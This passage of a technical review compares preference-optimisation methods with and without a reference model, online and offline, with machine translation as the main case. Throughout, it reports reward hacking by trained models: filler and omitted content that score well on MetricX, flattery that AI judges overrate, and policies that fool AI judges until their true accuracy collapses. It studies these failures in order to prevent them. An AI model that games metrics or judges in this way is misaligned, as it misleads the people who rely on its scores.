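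BLEU did not show the same improvement. In one of their comparisons, XCOMET rose from 73.5 to 82.3 while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 43.4. BLEU measures overlap with human reference translations, and a drop can be harmless, so the researchers also had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the Chinese translations. Its scores supported the suspicion that the model had partly learned to score well on the metric rather than translate better. When the researchers read 100 outputs, they found smoother phrasing in 28 and better accuracy in another 10, but omissions in 6. They suspect that MetricX rewards fluency so strongly that the model sometimes skips details, which is the same fault that M2PO's faithfulness grade is meant to correct.

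An alternative version of the training, which used an alignment tool that matched every stretch of output to some source sentence, however unrelated, failed completely. The model learned to produce polite filler. For "There is a technique element too", it wrote the Chinese for "Yes, I understand. Thank you.", which MetricX scored −0.53 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to −25 (worst). Ouyang and colleagues avoided the problem by using a different tool that can leave sentences unmatched, and by giving unmatched sentences the lowest possible score. MetricX was still the best of the four rewards they tested against human judgement, so they could not easily have solved the problem by choosing a better metric. *Mending the Holes* (2026) gives further examples of such failures in MetricX and likewise concludes that they lead to reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

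Offline preference training gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the metric. KIWI-XXL scores M2PO's candidates once, before training, and does not score the policy's later outputs. If no candidate contains polite filler, the policy can't learn by trial and error that filler scores well. It can still learn to prefer fluent translations that omit content, because the candidates already include some.

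Pombal and colleagues describe a related problem in evaluation called metric interference, which is using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. In one experiment, they trained a small model on 80,000 English-Chinese examples selected by XCOMET from a pool of 10 million. Compared with random selection, this raised the model's score on XCOMET without a human reference translation from 69.5 to 74.8, but lowered its BLEURT score from 59.7 to 59.1. In another experiment, they used COMET-22 to choose among 20 translations of each sentence. The CometKiwi score also rose, by 0.7 points, although CometKiwi played no part in the choice, while chrF fell by 3.5.

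Pombal and colleagues count preference optimisation as an indirect form of interference. They expect it to distort scores less than choosing among finished translations does, but they did not test this. To correct the distortion, they learn how the affected metric relates to several others on systems that never used it, then predict what its score should be for a system that did. On WMT24 data, this method ranked systems more accurately than the usual metrics for most language pairs.

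M2PO's automatic results are open to this objection because its pairs were chosen with KIWI-XXL, which belongs to the same family as the metrics used to evaluate the results, XCOMET and COMET-22. The coverage score has a similar weakness, since Gemini's task in the evaluation is nearly the same as GPT-4o-mini's task in training. The near tie between DPO, SimPO and CPO is probably more trustworthy than the size of any method's gain, because all three were trained on the same labels and any bias should raise their scores by similar amounts.

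## Can training be online and free of a reference model at once?

Training can be online and free of a reference model at once, but the two changes may not work well together. A fixed dataset limits how far a loss without a reference model can pull the policy, and online sampling removes that limit. In the closest experiments so far, which used a reinforcement learning method related to SimPO, online training was much less stable without a reference model than with one. The risk seems smaller when a program can check the answers, but translation depends on learned metrics and AI judges, and there is little evidence for that setting.

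### How a fixed dataset limits the policy

In offline training, each pair's weight in the gradient falls as the policy separates its two outputs. With SimPO at $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the weight is 0.73 when both outputs have the same average log-probability per token, and below 0.01 once the preferred output's average is more than 3 higher. The policy can still shift probability to outputs outside the dataset, but the training signal gradually shrinks towards zero.

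Online sampling renews the training signal at every step. Both outputs in a fresh pair come from the same policy, so their log-probabilities are often similar, and the pair's gradient weight starts again near 0.73 for SimPO or 0.5 for CPO's preference term. Without a reference model, a new pair therefore gets about the same weight as the first one, however far the policy has moved.

DPO takes that movement into account. As an invented example, suppose a judge prefers flattery and the policy has learned to flatter. In a fresh pair, the policy gives both answers a log-probability of −40. The reference model gives the flattering answer −70 and the plain one −45, so the reference margin is −25. If the judge again prefers the flattering answer, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ gives the pair a weight of $\sigma(-2.5)\approx0.08$, because the policy has already moved far towards flattery. Without the reference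 model, the weight is 0.5. The smaller weight slows learning if flattery improves the answers, but it limits the damage if the judge is wrong.

In offline training, CPO's NLL term is a second safeguard because it ties the policy to a fixed set of good outputs. In online training, the policy generates the preferred outputs itself, so they change as it changes. The coverage theory that supports fresh sampling offers little reassurance either, because it rests on the assumption that the target is the solution of the KL-regularised objective.

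### The loss that follows from reward plus entropy

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, identify the objective behind a loss without a reference model. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \mathcal{H}[\pi]=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

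From here the steps are the same as for DPO. The best policy and the reward written in terms of it are

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\Big),\qquad r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\alpha\log Z(x)$$

In the Bradley-Terry formula the term with $Z(x)$ cancels again, which leaves the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)=-\log\sigma(\alpha\,m_\theta)$$

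This is CPO's preference term, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. The two match because an entropy bonus is the same, up to a constant, as a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution, which CPO uses in place of a reference model.

The best policy under this objective depends only on the reward. If a judge gives two outputs the same score, the entropy solution makes them equally likely, even when one is fluent and the other is so odd that the starting model gives it a log-probability 160 lower. The KL-regularised solution keeps that difference. The entropy solution therefore has no protection against strange text that a judge overrates.

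SimPO differs from the derived loss in two ways: it averages log-probabilities over tokens and subtracts a constant margin $\gamma$. Çağatan and Akgün are clear that neither follows from their derivation and call both practical modifications. In fact the averaging nearly does follow if one divides the entropy bonus by the output's length. Solving that version gives

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+1\big)+c(x)$$

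where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels. The difference between two rewards is then SimPO's difference of averages plus a small correction, $\alpha(1/|y_w|-1/|y_l|)$. For outputs of 20 and 12 tokens with $\alpha=2$, the correction is only −0.07.

The margin is harder to justify as a model of preferences. With $\gamma=1$, the formula gives each of two equally good outputs a 27% chance of beating the other, but the two chances should add up to 100%. The margin works as a training device that requires the preferred output to score clearly higher than the other, and Çağatan and Akgün see it as a fixed substitute for the reference margin.

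### What happened when the entropy version went online

If SimPO is roughly the offline solution of reward plus entropy, one can also optimise that objective directly with fresh samples. Çağatan and Akgün did this on TL;DR with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs per prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. The two versions of the reward were

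$$r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_\phi(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $r_\phi$ is a trained reward model. The first version has a KL penalty and the second an entropy bonus. GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, compared the results with summaries written by people.

| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁷ | Entropy bonus, 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
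|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable | Not tested |
| Pythia 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimised | Overoptimised | Overoptimised |
| Pythia 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable | Not tested |

Without the KL penalty, every model overoptimised at the learning rate that had suited training with the penalty. Training worked for the smallest and largest models at a tenth of that rate, but the middle-sized model did not improve on its starting point with any of the six entropy coefficients tested.

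The entropy bonus does not seem to have helped, even in the stable runs. The 1B model did about as well with the bonus's coefficient set to zero, so the low learning rate probably kept training stable. Entropy fell during stable runs and rose during runs that overoptimised.

A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point when it drifts. The entropy bonus gives more reward to outputs that are unlikely under the policy, regardless of how likely they were at the start. Suppose the reward model overrates a garbled 30-token summary that has a log-probability of −60 under the policy and −200 under the reference model. With $\beta=0.05$, the KL penalty subtracts 7 from the summary's reward, while the entropy bonus, averaged over the 30 tokens, adds 0.1.

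The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers divided the entropy term by length but not the KL term. For a 50-token summary, even their largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, comes to about 0.01 per unit of log-probability, against 0.05 for the KL penalty. The entropy bonus may have been too weak to matter.

A further test makes that less likely. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign, so that the reward favoured low entropy, the 1B model trained stably at the higher learning rate. With a coefficient of 0.05, its win rates were competitive with those of the KL version, so the term was strong enough to change the outcome, at least for this model. At 2.8B the reversed version failed too: small coefficients stalled progress and larger ones led to overoptimisation.

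They also tested whether large individual updates caused the overoptimisation. For the 2.8B model, they cut the clipping range, which limits how much an update can change token probabilities, from 0.2 to 0.0001. The policy still moved further with each update and eventually overoptimised.

Each configuration ran only once, which matters most for the strange result that the middle-sized model was the least stable. Pure chance is a less likely explanation because that model collapsed at all six entropy settings. The experiments also cover only one task and one family of fairly weak models. The researchers had planned to add Anthropic's dialogue data but gave up when they could not get a DPO baseline to work.

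More importantly, these runs did not use SimPO's loss. SimPO learns from labelled pairs, while RLOO learns from numerical rewards, and the two can behave differently before they reach their common solution. The experiments suggest that online SimPO is risky, but a direct test would have to train SimPO and DPO on fresh pairs labelled by the same judge and compare them at several learning rates.

### Is the fixed dataset really what protects SimPO?

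Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works offline because the dataset and the constant margin partly substitute for the reference model. They measured the reference margin during DPO training of the 1B model and found that its batch average stayed within a narrow range. A constant could roughly replace a margin that varies so little, although batch averages don't show how much the margin differs between pairs.

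Their offline runs weaken the explanation. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is known to work for DPO, SimPO overoptimised on the 1B model with every margin they tried, and larger margins made the overoptimisation worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ it trained well. So without a reference model, the 1B model needed a lower learning rate both online and offline. A fixed dataset may give some protection, but a low learning rate seems at least as important. Meng and colleagues also credited a low learning rate with keeping SimPO close to its starting model.

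A baseline that He and colleagues compared with their own method provides some evidence on the fine-tuning half of CPO's loss. They repeatedly sampled several answers from Qwen2-7B and fine-tuned it on the one that an AI judge scored highest. This amounts to an online NLL term without a preference term or a reference model.

Training did not collapse. On harmlessness, the policy beat the starting model in 84.4% of comparisons, while online DPO beat it in 83.6%. The corresponding figures were 88.3% and 89.8% on helpfulness, and 98.1% and 78.5% on TL;DR. However, the policy's TL;DR summaries were about twice as long as online DPO's, which may have influenced the judge. Online CPO would add a push away from the rejected answer, and that push is the part most likely to need a reference model.

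### Moving the reference model along with the policy

A compromise is to keep the reference model but update it during training. In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the reference model should be the policy that generated the current data, not the original checkpoint. Their method divides training into phases. At the start of each phase, it copies the current policy and uses the copy to generate pairs for labelling. It then trains on those pairs with the copy as the reference model. Training in a single phase is ordinary offline DPO, while starting a new phase at every step makes training fully on-policy.

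They trained Gemma-2B with three losses and the same number of labelled pairs in every arm. The table gives percentage win rates against human-written responses, averaged over three runs.

| | Offline | On-policy, fixed reference | On-policy, moving reference (BPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on TL;DR | 72.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 |
| DPO on Helpfulness | 82.2 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| DPO on Harmlessness | 77.5 | 96.9 | 97.7 |
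| IPO, average of three tasks | 80.1 | 90.9 | 93.7 |
| SLiC, average of three tasks | 84.2 | 88.2 | 92.2 |

BPO performed well without frequent refreshes. With two phases, it scored 80.2% on TL;DR and 89.1% on Helpfulness, well above offline DPO and close to or better than on-policy DPO with a fixed reference. Needing so few phases would make human labelling feasible.

BPO's advantage does not come from a better reference model. Xu, Li and colleagues ran on-policy DPO with a fixed reference model that had already been trained with BPO, and DPO still did worse than BPO.

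However, the same small reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses. A less constrained policy should score higher on the reward it trains on, whether or not its responses improve, so these results cannot rule out overoptimisation. The tests by Çağatan and Akgün could detect it because they used a judge that was not part of training.

The fully on-policy version of BPO comes close to having no reference model. Its reference model is the policy itself, so every step is like the first step of ordinary DPO, with a weight of 0.5 on every pair. With IPO and SLiC, the weight is also constant. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one with this fixed weight, and the reference model has no effect on the calculation.

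One of the paper's side results is perhaps the nearest thing to a direct test of preference training that is online and effectively free of a reference model. With a single LoRA adapter, on-policy BPO quickly deteriorated. Xu, Li and colleagues tried using a moving average of past policies as the reference, but training still broke down within about 40 steps unless the average moved so slowly that it was practically a fixed reference. They stabilised BPO by training five adapters together and merging them to generate text. The adapters can differ from the merged model, so the margins need not cancel exactly, and averaging five adapters probably also smooths out errors.

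Later methods try to combine a moving baseline with a fixed one. Direct advantage regression (DAR), the method that He and colleagues propose, penalises distance from both the starting model and the policy that generated the latest samples. It fine-tunes on fresh samples and gives each one the weight

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

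Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy, $A$ measures how far the sample's reward lies above the average for its prompt, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the penalties for moving away from the starting model and the current policy, respectively. Suppose the current policy gives a sample a log-probability of −40 and the starting model gives it −60. If $\alpha$ makes up 10% of the total penalty, the first factor is $e^{-2}\approx0.14$. At 80% it is $e^{-16}$, about one in nine million, so the sample has practically no influence.

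DAR beat online DPO on all three tasks, with win rates of 98.3% versus 78.5% on TL;DR, 92.7% versus 89.8% on Helpfulness and 85.8% versus 83.6% on Harmlessness. Its Helpfulness responses were little more than half as long as online DPO's. Part of the gain may come from learning from scores instead of pairwise choices. When He and colleagues raised the fixed reference's share from 10% to 80%, responses became shorter and win rates fell. A small share for the starting model therefore worked better than a large one, but the tested range did not include zero.

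Another option is to replace the reference model only occasionally. *Scaling Up RL*, a 2025 study of long reinforcement learning runs, found that the KL penalty eventually dominates the loss and updates become very small. Its method therefore periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser. The penalty still keeps outputs varied and training stable, but no longer ties the policy to its original checkpoint.

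In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) suggest why such resets help. They argue that a policy exploiting a faulty reward often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in the output causes a large change in the score, although real quality rarely changes so abruptly. In their TL;DR experiments, resetting the reference model led training to flatter regions, where the reward model was also more accurate.

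They then drop the KL penalty and discourage sharp peaks directly, by penalising the size of the gradient. In their experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty whether the rewards came from a reward model, rules or an AI judge. In one example, a small Qwen model was trained on school mathematics using a slightly larger Qwen judge that was given the correct answers. Accuracy kept improving with the gradient penalty, but without it the gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to fool the judge and its true accuracy collapsed.

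This is a promising way to train online without a reference model, but it may not save computation. The method needs a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters, which takes more computation than a reference model's forward pass. The theory also assumes that outputs vary continuously, which text does not, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not rule out a reward that is wrong over a wide, flat region. A judge that consistently rewards flattery might produce such a region.

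### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

Some large reinforcement learning recipes have already dropped the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, abandoned the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one remains accurate however unusual the policy's reasoning becomes. There is more reason to keep the policy close to a reference model when the reward comes from a reward model, which can lose accuracy on unusual outputs.

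Results on mathematics support leaving out the KL penalty. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that GRPO without the penalty raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.5% to 54.0%, and that removing the penalty made relatively little difference for any of the methods tested.

The benefit of removing the penalty can fade in longer training. *APO* (2025) trained models that reason about images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and did better on reasoning at most steps, but its reasoning later declined while the model with the penalty kept improving. The model with the penalty was also consistently better on general benchmarks. A correct reward for one task therefore does not protect abilities it does not measure.

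Policies can also exploit checkable rewards. Many rule-based rewards give credit for putting the answer in the right format, and Ackermann and colleagues found that a policy can optimise for the format at the expense of the mathematics.

When the judge is a fallible AI, which is the harder case, the evidence for a KL penalty is less clear than the Pythia experiments suggest. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out both when they trained small judges to predict known scores and when they trained policies against those judges, and they found that adding it did not improve performance in either case. The policies that learned to fool judges with invented usage rules came from this set-up, so training without a penalty did not prevent reward hacking. But a KL penalty may not reliably prevent it either, because a weak penalty leaves room for hacking and a strong one also blocks real improvement.

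The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues began with capable chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, while the Pythia models were older and weaker. The two studies also used different judges, methods and learning rates, so comparing them can't show which of these factors determines whether a reference model is worth keeping.

### Online training for translation

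M²PO began as an offline method without a reference model, and its online version added one. The original *M²PO* ranked a fixed set of translations and trained with CPO's loss. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for a 14-billion-parameter translation model that also follows instructions on style, terminology and format.

At each step, the current policy writes eight translations of a source text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores each from 0 to 100 for meaning and grammar, with a human reference translation to help it where one exists. The ranking gives four pairs, matched as in the offline version, and each pair enters the loss

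$$-w\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})-m\big)$$

where $w$ is the pair's weight and $m$ is a margin proportional to the difference in scores. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. If two translations score 92 and 60, and the margin equals the score difference divided by 100, then $m=0.32$. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy margin must exceed the reference margin by 3.2 before the sigmoid weight falls below one half.

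This loss has no NLL term and no ranking loss over the whole list, both of which helped to stabilise the offline version. Instead, it uses the frozen model to keep the trained model from drifting. Wang and colleagues do not explain the change, but it probably added little overhead because they trained a LoRA adapter.

The online stage raised average translation quality from 4.23 to 4.55 on a scale of 1 to 5. The share of translations scoring at least 4 rose from 74.8% to 89.4%. Instruction-following improved much less, from 4.08 to 4.13, as expected when the judge scored only the translation.

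DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both the training rewards and the final scores, though with different instructions, so the policy may have partly learned to produce what that model scores highly. Official human ratings were not yet available. By that model's scores, online preference training with a reference model can work for translation. The experiments do not show that either the fresh samples or the reference model was necessary, because they include no offline run from the same starting point and no online run without the reference model.

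A later stage of the same system's training also used a frozen model, but as a teacher to imitate rather than a baseline to stay near. The compact policy wrote translations and learned to match the next-token probabilities that a larger model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, assigned at each position. This raised instruction-following from 4.13 to 4.38 and quality from 4.55 to 4.67.

Other online translation systems use reinforcement learning. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model both to translate and to correct its own drafts. For each source sentence, the model writes eight translations and then eight corrected versions of each. The reward for a corrected version is its CometKiwi score plus a measure of its overlap with a human reference translation, and the reward for a draft is the average reward of its corrections. The corrections make only small changes to a draft,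 so comparing them gives a less noisy signal than comparing entirely separate translations.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the WMT24 test sets. MT-R1-Zero is an earlier method that uses GRPO without the correction step, and both methods used the same amount of training data. chrF++ is a version of chrF that also counts matching words.

| | Finnish, chrF++ | Finnish, XCOMET | Turkish, chrF++ | Turkish, XCOMET |
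|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.9 | 58.2 | 44.8 | 63.0 |
| MT-R1-Zero | 47.5 | 69.8 | 47.1 | 69.0 |
| PEGRL | 49.0 | 76.5 | 48.0 | 73.5 |

Two AI judges that had no part in training also preferred PEGRL. For Finnish, Gemini 3 Pro preferred PEGRL's translation in 540 of 998 cases and MT-R1-Zero's in 310, while GPT-5.2 preferred PEGRL's in 627 and MT-R1-Zero's in 361.

Neural scores and word overlap both rose here, whereas offline CPO often raised neural scores but lowered word overlap. The difference is probably due to the reward, which included overlap with human reference translations. Such a reward ties the policy to human text, with or without a reference model, but it requires a human translation of every training sentence.

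Shen and colleagues do not say whether they used a KL penalty, so their results do not show whether online translation training needs one. They also do not test CPO's or SimPO's loss on fresh pairs. A trainer who wants to try this for translation has no close precedent, and would be wise to start with a low learning rate and check the outputs with a judge that was not used in training.
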